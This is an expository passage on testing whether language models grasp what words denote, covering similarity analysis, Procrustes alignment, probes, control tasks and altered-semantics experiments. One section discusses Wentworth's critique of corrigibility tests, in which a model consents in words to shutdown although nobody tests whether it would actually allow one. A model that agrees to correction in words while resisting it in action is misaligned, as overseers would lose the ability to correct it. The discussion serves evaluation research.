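An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorize definitions that they can't apply, and that Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same questions. The researchers reply to a similar concern with examples that they think anyone who understood the concept would get right. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but could not give a possible length for the missing side when the other two were 7 and 2. Examples chosen for this purpose can't show how often people would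 fail, so the claim that no human would answer as the models did needs more support. The finding that a correct definition doesn't guarantee correct use does not depend on that claim.

The critique also mistakenly halves the error rates of 0.40 for generation and editing. It argues that doubling error rates makes them look worse, and it halves all the figures to undo this, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rates. A better objection to the generation rate is that the tasks included constraints unrelated to the concept. A model that wrote a good analogy but left out the required word "gravity" could fail without misapplying "analogy".

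Beger and colleagues adapted the design for five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but tested rules for grid puzzles instead of English words. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The models solved between 63% and 89% of 400 well-known puzzles in the usual way. They also had to write the rule as a program, judge solutions, create a new pair, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. They passed all five of these tasks on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles.

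Some of that drop is arithmetic, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 59% of the time. Comparing the models' answers with their own programs is more informative. When a model had written a program that passed the puzzle's examples but got another task wrong, the program gave the same wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. In most of these cases, the model had written down a rule that would have avoided the mistake. This looks like the pattern in the Potemkin study, although a model can also make a mistake applying a rule to a large grid, and most of the models ran at low reasoning settings.

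The experiment also suggests that testers should repeat a test with new cases. Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks and gave it ten new sets of questions on each. It failed at least one set on 15 of the 20 puzzles. There is weaker evidence that using different tasks finds more failures than repeating one. Five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, against 20.2% for one task repeated five times. Without the task of creating a new pair, however, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%.

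### Words about an outcome

A model's answer about how it would behave is different from its actual behavior. Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, discusses an experiment in which a user types "I need to shut you down to adjust your goals" and asks the model to consent, which it does. An imaginary researcher takes this as evidence that the model is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Wentworth objects that nobody in the experiment tried to shut anything down, which would involve pressing a button or stopping the program. How a system would respond to that is a separate question from how it replies to a sentence about it. The researcher has confused a symbol, the words "shut you down", with its referent, the event those words describe.

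Wentworth proposes a better experiment, using a system that writes plans and carries them out by sending commands to other software. The tester would pause the system and add "the user is trying to shut me down" to its record of observations. If the system then planned to allow the shutdown and carried out the plan, this would be evidence that the system is corrigible, but not that the same language model is corrigible in every use.

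One reader replied that people often treat words as good enough evidence. Someone who meets a chemist called John writes "Met John. Chemist" in a diary rather than "Met a man who said he was John". Wentworth's point still matters more for models than for people, because we have much less experience of how models' statements relate to their behavior. If a tester has found that a system's behavior usually matches its statements, those statements become better evidence.

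How much the confusion matters in a semantic test depends on the word. A model that sorts poems is sorting the things "haiku" applies to, because a haiku consists of words, but a model that sorts written descriptions of cups is still relating words to other words. The shop's test avoids this by using photographs, but the shop should also check the tags that appear on its website. If it later buys a robot to pack orders, it will also need to check what the robot puts in the box, because a system could correctly answer "I would pack the teacup" and then pack the egg cup.

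## Comparing the model's word geometry with things outside text

The tableware shop tested its model by asking about one item at a time. A tester who can read a model's internal numbers can also test for structural match by comparing the whole arrangement of its word vectors or hidden states with an arrangement of things. For example, the vector for "red" should be closer to the one for "orange" than to the one for "blue". If the distances between vectors match the distances between colours across many words, the model has learned something about how colours relate to one another. This may also settle which word goes with which colour, depending on how regular the arrangement is.

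### Comparing two sets of similarities

Representational similarity analysis compares two arrangements without converting one into the other. The tester makes one table of how similar each pair of words is for the model and another of how similar the corresponding things are, then checks whether both tables rank the pairs in the same order. Let C be the number of comparisons on which the tables agree about which of two pairs is more similar, and D the number on which they disagree. If there are no ties, Kendall's rank correlation is

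τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The following figures for four colour words are invented.

| Pair | Distance between the colours | Similarity of the word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange | 40 | 0.80 |
| orange, yellow | 45 | 0.70 |
| red, yellow | 80 | 0.75 |
| red, blue | 110 | 0.60 |
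| orange, blue | 130 | 0.40 |
| yellow, blue | 150 | 0.50 |

Six pairs allow 15 comparisons, and the columns give opposite orders for two of them. Orange is closer to yellow than red is, but in the vectors red is closer. The vectors also reverse the order of orange and yellow by closeness to blue. So τ is (13 − 2)/15, or about 0.73.

If someone exchanged the vectors for "red" and "yellow", τ would fall to 0.47, and the tester might notice. But exchanging "orange" and "yellow" would leave it at 0.73, because two comparisons would still be wrong, though a different two. A good score here, like a good match with similarity ratings, can hide a mix-up between similar words. Four words are also too few for a real test. They can be paired with four colours in only 24 ways, so a random pairing has a 1 in 24 chance of being the best one. Testers use more words and shuffle the pairing many times to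 see how often a random pairing scores as well.

### Mapping with labelled anchors

To find out which thing a word matches, a tester needs a mapping from one space to the other. The tester supplies the counterparts of some words, called anchors, for instance by pairing the vector for "red" with the colour red. The tester then finds the mapping that best fits the anchors and tries it on other words.

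One common procedure, Procrustes analysis, can only rotate and reflect a space, so the distances within it stay the same. Write aᵢ for the vector of the i-th thing, bᵢ for the vector of its word and R for the mapping. After centring both spaces and giving them the same number of dimensions, the tester looks for the R that minimizes

Σ |R aᵢ − bᵢ|², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I prevents R from stretching the space. To find R, the tester puts the vectors into the columns of two matrices, A and B, and uses singular value decomposition to write BAᵀ as UΣVᵀ. U and V only rotate or reflect, while Σ only stretches. Leaving out Σ gives R = UVᵀ.

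Linear regression is more flexible, because it can stretch some directions and ignore others. This helps when only a few of the thousands of numbers in a hidden state relate to colour. But if the vectors have more numbers than there are anchors, a regression can usually fit the anchors perfectly even if the tester paired them at random, so only its accuracy on words that were not anchors is evidence of a match.

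### Four hues and eight mappings

Suppose red, yellow, green and blue are equally spaced around a circle in that order, and the vectors for the four words are arranged the same way. Of the 24 ways to pair words with hues, 16 match opposite hues, such as red and green, with neighboring word vectors, so comparing distances rules them out. The other eight preserve every distance, as with the four towns at the corners of a square.

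| Mapping | "red" | "yellow" | "green" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yellow | green | blue |
| 2 | yellow | green | blue | red |
| 3 | green | blue | red | yellow |
| 4 | blue | red | yellow | green |
| 5 | red | blue | green | yellow |
| 6 | yellow | red | blue | green |
| 7 | green | yellow | red | blue |
| 8 | blue | green | yellow | red |

The first four mappings rotate the circle, and the last four also flip it. Each hue appears twice under each word, so the distances give no reason to match "red" with red rather than blue. Representational similarity analysis gives all eight mappings the same score.

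If the tester makes "red" an anchor, only mappings 1 and 5 remain, and they differ over yellow and blue. Adding "green" as a second anchor would not distinguish them, because green is opposite red in both. Adding "yellow" or "blue" instead would leave only mapping 1.

Irregular spacing can also single out one pairing without any anchors. If yellow moves 30 degrees towards red, the four gaps around the circle become 60, 120, 90 and 90 degrees, and only one pairing preserves them all. But if errors in the model's vectors are as large as the differences between the gaps, several pairings will again fit about equally well.

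In general, fixing a rotation or reflection in a space of d dimensions takes d anchors that point in independent directions from the centre. The circle therefore needs two anchors, and a colour space that also includes lightness needs three. By this rule, hidden states would need thousands, but real vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so a much smaller number can give an approximate match. Søgaard notes that researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages, using as anchors only the numbers from 1 to 50 or a few dozen loan words.

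### Colours and directions

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied representational similarity analysis, a method first used by neuroscientists, to colour words. In a survey, 51 people had named each of 330 colour chips. For each name, Abdou and colleagues averaged the positions of the chips given that name, in a colour space like the one Cheng and Cotterell used. They compared the average positions for the 18 most common names with hidden states from three language models, including BERT. They got each name's hidden state by putting the name in sentences such as "the skirt is red" and averaging the results.

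BERT's best layer had a τ of 0.24, which means the model and the colour space agreed on about 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. No significant correlation remained when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the match is probably real. But it is weak, and an older kind of model that gives each word a single fixed vector did almost as well, with 0.23. The match also came mostly from broad groups of colours. For example, "violet" was close to "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive", but the order within such groups did not match consistently. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about whether a model confuses violet with purple.

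Abdou and colleagues also used regression to predict a chip's colour from the vectors of its names. For BERT, the regression explained 76 percentage points more of the variation in colour than it did with shuffled colours. This figure isn't comparable with the τ of 0.24, because the two measure different things. The same few names covered all the chips, so most test chips probably shared names with chips used to fit the regression. The result therefore doesn't show that the mapping would work for a new colour word.

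The study suggests why text helps with some colours more than others. Colour names matched the colour space better when they described a wide variety of nouns, and less well when they often occurred in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army". This is plausible because a text about the Red Army contains little information about what red things look like.

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Patel and Pavlick gave language models examples that anchored words to directions or colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the experiments in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). The direction examples paired words with positions in a small grid, and models could then handle grids and related direction words that were not in the examples. The colour examples paired names with RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light in a colour. OpenAI's GPT-3 did well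 at predicting the codes of colours related to the examples.

The examples were necessary because a grid looks the same after a reflection that swaps left and right. Once an example has settled which side is left, a model that has learned how directions relate can infer other directions. Patel and Pavlick suggest that text-only models may have learned enough structure to need only a little data about the world. The evidence for this is weaker for colours than for directions, since many web pages list colour names with their RGB codes. GPT-3 may have memorised some of those pairs, and its success would then not depend on how its colour words relate to one another.

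### Places and dates

Places are a good test because their positions are easy to check and irregular enough to rule out most wrong pairings of words with places. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that a very simple text statistic, word co-occurrence, can recover some properties of maps on its own.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They ran 39,585 place names through each model and trained a regression to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state for its name. This method is closely related to the probes in the next section. They did the same for places in the United States and New York City, and for the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines. The table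 gives R², the share of the variation in position or date that the regression explained for names not used to train it.

| Data | Number of names | R² for the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.911 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 |
| Entertainment | 31,321 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 |

A high R² for the world does not prove that the model's own geometry resembles a map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the hidden states might record only which country a place is in. The regression could then learn each country's position from the labelled places and put every French town in the middle of France, so the map would come from the regression rather than the model.

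To check this, they fitted the regression with one country left out at a time. A place's error was the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the regression had learned from other places in the same country and 0.164 when it had not. Knowledge of countries alone can't easily explain an error as low as 0.164 for countries the regression had never seen, though they allow that the model could combine other yes-or-no features, such as membership of larger regions. In New York, leaving out a whole borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from chance.

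The regression tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features, while the regression has memorized how to convert them into latitude and longitude. The model supplies relations among places, and labelled places determine where those relations belong on a map, as anchors do for colours on the colour circle.

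### Photographs

Maps and colour charts cover only a few kinds of word. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) compared language models with computer vision models for thousands of nouns in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* For each noun, they averaged a vision model's vectors for at least 100 photographs, and averaged a language model's hidden states for the noun in Wikipedia sentences. They used Procrustes analysis, with 70% of the nouns as anchors, to align the two spaces. They then mapped the averaged photograph vectors for the remaining nouns into the language model's space and searched for the nearest of 79,059 names.

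With the best pair of models, the right name was among the nearest 100 for 64.1% of the nouns. Random choice would give about 0.15%, and a mapping that used only the length and frequency of the names reached 0.6%. The right name was the nearest for about one noun in 20. Larger language models matched the vision models better, and 297 anchors were enough for results well above chance.

The success rate was 57.2% for names with a single meaning and 25.4% for those with four or more. A vector averaged over many sentences mixes the senses of a word like "bat", so the difference may reflect how the researchers calculated the vectors as much as what the model has learned.

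Li and colleagues argue that language and vision models learn from independent data and can only resemble each other because both model the world. The independence is less clear for the best vision model, because its training included category labels that people had given to photographs. Another vision model, trained without labels to fill in missing parts of photographs, still reached about 55%. However, people had sorted all the test photographs by noun before the researchers averaged them. The experiment therefore shows that the two kinds of model arrange these categories similarly, but not that either would have divided the world into the same categories.

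Requiring only that the right name be among the nearest 100 is also a low standard for denotation. In one of the paper's examples, the names nearest to photographs of a royal palm include "royal palm", "coconut palm", "banyan tree" and "elm tree". The model passes this item, but the result hardly shows that "royal palm" denotes royal palms rather than another tree. A parks department should check whether the right name is closer to the photographs than the names of similar trees are.

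### Alignment without anchors

Bender and Koller proposed a second thought experiment, in which a system receives large collections of English text and photographs, but nothing that connects them. They doubted it could answer questions about what a photograph shows. Li and colleagues consider this misleading, because a simple mapping could connect two spaces with the same structure. But every method they tried for finding the mapping without anchors failed. Some recovered when given a partly correct mapping to start from, which suggests that the structure contained useful information, but not enough for those methods to find the mapping from scratch.

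Two years later, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, succeeded with pairs of text models. An embedding here is a vector for a whole passage of text. The researchers had two models, a million embeddings from each, and no passage in common. They trained a network to translate the first model's embeddings into the second model's space, with three main requirements:

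- A second network, trained to distinguish translations from genuine embeddings, should be unable to do so.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return it to where it started.
- Translation should preserve how similar the passages are to one another.

On the colour circle, all eight mappings would meet these requirements, so the method can only work if the embeddings are irregular enough to rule out the alternatives. The embeddings tested were irregular enough. For new passages from the same source, the translated embedding was closer to the right one than to any of the other 8,191 between 82% and 100% of the time, depending on the models. The translation needed a lot of data. For one pair of models, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the first model, 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs.

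This is a strong result about text models, but it isn't Bender and Koller's experiment. Both spaces came from text, so the method resembles matching two Chinese dictionaries with each other, which Harnad's learner could do without finding out what any character denotes. Jha and colleagues also translated to and from CLIP, a model trained partly on images. Accuracy ranged from almost 0% to 72%, and the items were still passages of text, not photographs.

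Matching words with photographs without anchors also relies on the assumption, which no text can confirm, that people use words in similar ways when the things they denote look similar. This is often true of colours and animals. It is a poor guide for "egg cup" and "measuring cup", which occur in similar kitchen sentences but denote things that look different, or for "salt shaker" and "sugar shaker", which are used differently but may denote things that look identical.

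### Sight, touch and movement

A model can match people well on one kind of feature and poorly on another. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. It used two existing surveys in which people had rated words on many scales, some about the senses and others about bodily movement. Researchers can treat each word's ratings as its position in a space.

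Xu and colleagues found that the models resembled people most on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less on sensory features, and hardly at all on movement features. Models that had also learned from images were closer to people on features related to vision. A text-only model might therefore place "cup" correctly among containers and drinks but be a poor guide to how people hold one. Abdou and colleagues had found no major difference between text-only models and models trained with images, but their test was preliminary and covered only colour words.

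Qiu (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction alone and reporting that a model's representations match people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. The two conclusions are compatible if text conveys how concepts relate overall but leaves out much of what people learn by touching and moving things. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that, in a later study, training a model on some of the human ratings considerably improved its performance on sensory and movement features. A tester who retrains a model this way should report the result as a property of the retrained model, since the ratings supply information that the original text may not have contained.

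### Weak and strong reference

Søgaard counts such matches as evidence of weak reference, which is reference to another representation, but not of strong reference, which is reference to the world itself. His main argument starts from the bilingual dictionaries, which he says could not have been extracted if models learned only how words relate within a language. He concludes that models must have learned more.

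Building dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of English and German works because the relations among words are rich and similar in the two languages. Those relations alone could make the vectors line up perfectly, so the dictionaries don't establish that the words denote what we intend. The vectors would also line up if every word in both languages had its denotation permuted in the same way. Someone who denies that models refer to anything can therefore accept that the method works.

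Photographs are better evidence, because a camera connects each picture with a thing. But the alignment studies test only the connection from word to photograph, not the one from photograph to thing. The vector for "royal palm" may match a set of photographs, but the set shows royal palms because somebody pointed a camera at royal palms and somebody else sorted the pictures correctly. If people had mislabelled another species as royal palms throughout the collection, the model could match the photographs perfectly and still be wrong about which trees are royal palms.

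Søgaard answers that people generally have no direct access to things either, only to representations of them. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that a model have access to the world without representations. It is less convincing as a comparison with people, because their representations of trees change when they look at a tree. *Language writ large* bases the objection on this connection, arguing that models trained on text lack the sensory and bodily contact through which people link words to referents, however coherent the models' output is.

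*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (Pavlick, 2023) examines whether language models are good models of the human mind. Pavlick argues that if researchers can find no measurable difference between the concepts of a text-only system and those of a system with senses, they have little basis for claiming that the senses matter to that question. The differences that Xu and colleagues found suggest that the senses do matter for some features. Even if those differences disappeared, the dispute about strong reference would continue, because two systems could have the same internal arrangement while only one had any contact with elms.

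Weak reference is useful to a tester if someone has checked the second part of the connection. The parks department could use photographs of trees that a botanist identified on site, so that a match with the photographs would also be a match with the trees. It should report the mapping's mistakes, how many anchors it used and who supplied them, because the mapping is a readout that comes from the tester, not the model. Suppose the department has photographs for 40 tree names and uses 20 as anchors, and the mapping gets 18 of the other 20 right but swaps elm and beech. That 90% score would be good evidence that the model's geometry reflects how trees look, but anyone who used the mapping to find elms would find beeches instead.

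## Reading denotations from hidden states with probes

Gurnee and Tegmark predicted a place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state for its name. Their regression was a probe, a small model that a tester trains to predict some fact from another model's hidden states. Probes can also look for facts that the text doesn't state. For example, a model might process the text "The teacup is in the left box. Someone swaps the boxes." Anyone who understands "swaps" can work out that the teacup is now on the right. If a probe can predict the teacup's current position from the hidden state, the model may be interpreting "left" and "swaps" as people do. But the probe may have learned to interpret those words itself, and much of the work in a good probing experiment goes into ruling this out.

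### Training and testing a probe

The tester writes several thousand short texts about the two boxes. A teacup or some other object starts on the left in half of them and on the right in the rest. Someone then either swaps the boxes or only taps them. The tester runs the model on each text and saves the hidden state at the final full stop, which can reflect the whole text. The tester then labels each hidden state "left" or "right" according to where the object ends up. These labels have to come from the situation described, because a probe trained on the model's own answers would learn the model's mistakes too.

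The simplest kind of probe is linear. If h is the hidden state, the probe calculates

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. A nonlinear probe first passes h through one or more extra layers, which lets it learn more complicated rules.

The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on texts it was not trained on. These should differ from the training texts by more than a word or two, so it is better to hold out all the texts about certain objects and all the texts that phrase the story in certain ways. The tester should also use a separate set of texts to choose which of the model's layers to probe, since the best score out of 40 layers will be partly luck.

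### When the probe does the interpreting

Suppose the hidden state records only two facts about the wording: which side the text mentioned and whether it used "swaps" or "taps".

| Side mentioned | Verb | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| left | taps | left |
| left | swaps | right |
| right | taps | right |
| right | swaps | left |

In this case the model has not computed where the object is, but a probe could learn the four rows of the table and be right about every new text. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, call this explanation the syntactic record hypothesis. It is possible whenever the hidden states preserve the text. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe with enough examples could then learn any task.

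A linear probe could not learn this table from the record alone. Let s be 1 if the text mentions the right side and 0 if it mentions the left, and let v be 1 for "swaps" and 0 for "taps". A linear probe outputs "right" when as + cv + b is greater than 0, for some weights a and c and bias b. Getting the two "right" rows correct requires a + b > 0 and c + b > 0, which add up to a + c + 2b > 0. Getting the two "left" rows correct requires b ≤ 0 and a + c + b ≤ 0, which add up to a + c + 2b ≤ 0. These sums contradict each other, so no choice of a, b and c gets all four rows correct.

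Many researchers prefer linear probes for this kind of reason, but a linear probe could still calculate the position itself. A real hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and one of them, p, might be 1 when the text contains both "right" and "swaps" and 0 otherwise. The probe could then calculate s + v − 2p, which is 1 when the object is on the right and 0 when it is on the left. Linear probes can also miss facts that a model stores in a more complicated form.

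### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. A probe might do well by memorizing words. In an example from *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), it learns that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", regardless of the word's role in the sentence.

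To make a control task, the tester gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and relabels all the sentences accordingly. If "walk" happens to get the tag for adjectives, it is an adjective wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these tags from its training text, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing them. The selectivity of a probe is

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

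Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
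| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicted random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking it to ten hidden units made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a common method of restraining a network by randomly switching off parts of it during training, did not reliably help. The last row also shows that raw accuracy can mislead, because a probe reached 96.3% on a network that had learned nothing about context. Selectivity also changes the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gives slightly higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because a probe can identify individual words more easily there.

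Critics question whether random tags are a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in a control task, so the best model for the control task just memorizes each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the probes compared, although the paper's other results suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative, which is to count the bits needed to describe the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A probe then scores worse if it is complex or needs a lot of data, and the paper reports that this measure requires less tuning of the probe.

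A bigger problem for a test of denotation is that a probe would also be highly selective if it worked out the teacup's position from a record of the words. It would do well on the real labels, which follow a rule, and badly on random ones. As Jin and Rinard note, random labels destroy the structure that such a probe would use, so they cannot show whether a probe works this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, however, takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

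Random labels are still useful against simpler shortcuts if the tester designs them for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run would succeed. Copying worked more often for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. A tester with the two boxes could similarly shuffle labels among texts that mention the same side, to check that the probe isn't just detecting the word "left" or "right".

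### Nonsense words

A probe can also use the ordinary associations of words. If most of the texts put teacups on the shelf and forks in the drawer, the probe can predict where an object is from its name instead of from the events of the story. The tester can remove this cue by replacing the name with a made-up word such as "dax".

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested grammar probes with nonsense words, a method they called Jabberwocky probing after Lewis Carroll's poem. They trained probes on normal sentences to predict which words are grammatically connected, then tested them on sentences in which invented words replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The grammar was unchanged, so a probe that relied only on grammar should have done equally well on both.

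When tested on nonsense words instead of real ones, one kind of probe found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct connections between words, across three language models. With BERT, it still beat a baseline that ignored context by 20.4 points. Another kind of probe measured grammatical distances between words. For BERT, its lead over a simple baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 with real words to 0.037 with nonsense words. For GPT-2, this second probe did slightly worse on nonsense words than a rule that connects each word to the next one.

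Hall Maudslay and Cotterell warn that the probe may have caused the drop, because they trained the probes only on normal sentences. Arps, Samih and colleagues addressed this in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models* (2022) by training probes on nonsense too. They also built their nonsense sentences, such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills", from real words that the language model had probably seen before. Their probe predicted the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words. It was right 84.4% of the time on normal text and 73.7% when they replaced two-thirds of the words in both the training and test sentences. Some replacements may have broken the grammar, which could explain part of this drop. The probe's lead over the same probe on a randomized network hardly changed, from 26.5 percentage points to 25.2.

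A lower score on nonsense words doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the information. A high score rules out help from familiar associations, but the probe could still be relying on the syntactic record. For example, "The dax is in the left box. Someone swaps the boxes" still contains "left" and "swaps", and a probe could work out the answer from those two words.

### Changing what the instructions do

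Jin and Rinard tested this remaining possibility using a language in which they could specify the meaning of every word. The language controls a robot on an eight-by-eight grid and has five instructions: *move*, *turnRight*, *turnLeft*, *putMarker* and *pickMarker*. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and preceded each with five pairs of grids, showing the grid before and after the program runs. They then trained a language model from scratch to predict this text, which did not include the intermediate grids. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

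While the model wrote programs, Jin and Rinard saved its hidden states and trained probes to predict three facts about the robot partway through: which way it was facing, how far it was from its starting point and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one extra layer and 82.3% for a probe with two.

They then tested whether the probes were interpreting a record of the instructions:

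1. They kept the programs and the saved hidden states exactly as they were.
2. They changed what the instructions do. In one version, *turnRight* and *turnLeft* exchanged meanings. In another, all five instructions got a new meaning, so that, for example, *turnRight* moved the robot forward and *move* turned it left.
3. They ran the same programs again from the same starting grids and recorded where the robot went under the new meanings.
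4. They trained new probes to predict these new facts from the original hidden states.
5. They compared the accuracy of the new probes with that of the old ones.

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "*turnRight*, *move*".

| Meanings | What the robot does | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | turns right, then moves | one square east, facing east |
| Turns exchanged | turns left, then moves | one square west, facing west |
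| All changed | moves, then turns left | one square north, facing west |

The old probe learned the original meanings from the hidden states more easily than a new probe learned the new ones, as we would expect if the states contain the robot's actual position. If the states contained only the words of the program, the new probe could learn the new meanings about as easily as the old probe learned the original ones.

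| Probe | Original | Turns exchanged | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One extra layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two extra layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The evidence is the gap between a probe's scores for the original and altered meanings, and some of these gaps are small. Exchanging the turns lowered the best probe's score by only 1.7 points. This is less surprising given that exchanging left and right usually just mirrors the robot's path, and a probe that can read the true position can learn to reflect it. Still, the 82.3% does not measure how much the model had worked out, since a probe could score 76.1% for meanings the model had never learned.

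The course of training supports Jin and Rinard's interpretation. At one early point, the model wrote the same program every time, nine *pickMarker* instructions in a row. Probes often scored well in this period because there were so few programs to interpret, but they scored about equally well with the turns exchanged, so the high scores did not count in the model's favor. In the second half of training, the gaps tended to grow as the model got better at writing correct programs. The correlation was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons in the table.

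Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model was recalling positions from its training data. All its training programs had at least six instructions, so it had never received a grid showing the result of the first three. After the third instruction, the probe with one extra layer still got the robot's direction right 76.7% of the time and its position 80.1% of the time.

### A fairer change of meaning

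When all five instructions change, four of them turn the robot, up from two. The extra turns may make the robot harder to follow, in which case part of the drop has nothing to do with the model. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) set out conditions for a fair comparison and say that the baselines in a 2023 version of their experiment did not meet them.

Write A(m, p) for a probe's accuracy when the language model has learned from programs with meanings m and the probe has to predict facts under meanings p. Let O be the original meanings and C the changed ones. The ideal experiment would train a second language model on programs with the changed meanings and measure

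A(O, O) − A(C, O)

The probe has the same task in both terms, so any difference comes from the language model. But training a second model takes a lot of compute, and for a large model it is usually infeasible. A simpler test measures A(O, O) − A(O, C), which needs only new labels and a new probe. If A(O, C) is at least as large as A(C, O), this test subtracts at least as much as the ideal experiment, so a positive result guarantees that the ideal experiment's result would also be positive. Jin and Rinard add the condition that A(C, C) is at least as large as A(O, O), which gives the same guarantee with the two sets of meanings reversed.

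They met both conditions by rotating the meanings of *turnRight*, *turnLeft* and *move* among the three instructions. Random programs use these instructions equally often, so neither set of meanings should be harder to learn. The gaps were still positive for all three kinds of probe. Raw accuracy can be misleading, since the two nonlinear probes scored higher where their gaps were smaller. For programs of lengths whose results the model had seen in training, they scored about 48% and 51%, with gaps of 12 and 15 points. For shorter and longer programs, they scored about 52% and 58%, with gaps of only 4 and 7 points.

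When Jin and Rinard swapped only the meanings of the two turns, the gap was close to zero. They attribute this to the fact that the swapped meanings mirror the originals, and stress that one failed comparison is not evidence that the model lacks the information. A tester should therefore try several changes of meaning.

The test works only if the changed meanings would have produced different text, which limits its use for ordinary words. Jin and Rinard ask what English would look like if "dog" were an adverb, a question nobody can answer. A permutation of every word's denotation, as in Putnam's argument, would produce exactly the same text, so the test cannot rule it out. The test is most useful for words that change a situation according to a clear rule, such as "left", "swaps", "adds" and "removes".

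In the two-box example, the tester could redefine "taps" to mean exchanging the boxes and "swaps" to mean leaving them alone, then relabel the texts and train a new probe. An English-language model may encode "swaps" more clearly than "taps", since swapping usually affects the following text more. The tester should therefore check that a probe can recover both words equally well before treating a gap in accuracy between the original and new probes as evidence about whether the hidden states encode position.

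### Larger models

Since then, researchers have probed much larger models as the models do practical work. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studied two models that repair software by reading files, editing code and running tests. The researchers collected 22,714 attempts at 1,231 tasks and trained linear probes to predict, among other things, whether the current version of the code would pass all its tests. They split the data by task, so no task appeared in both the training and test sets.

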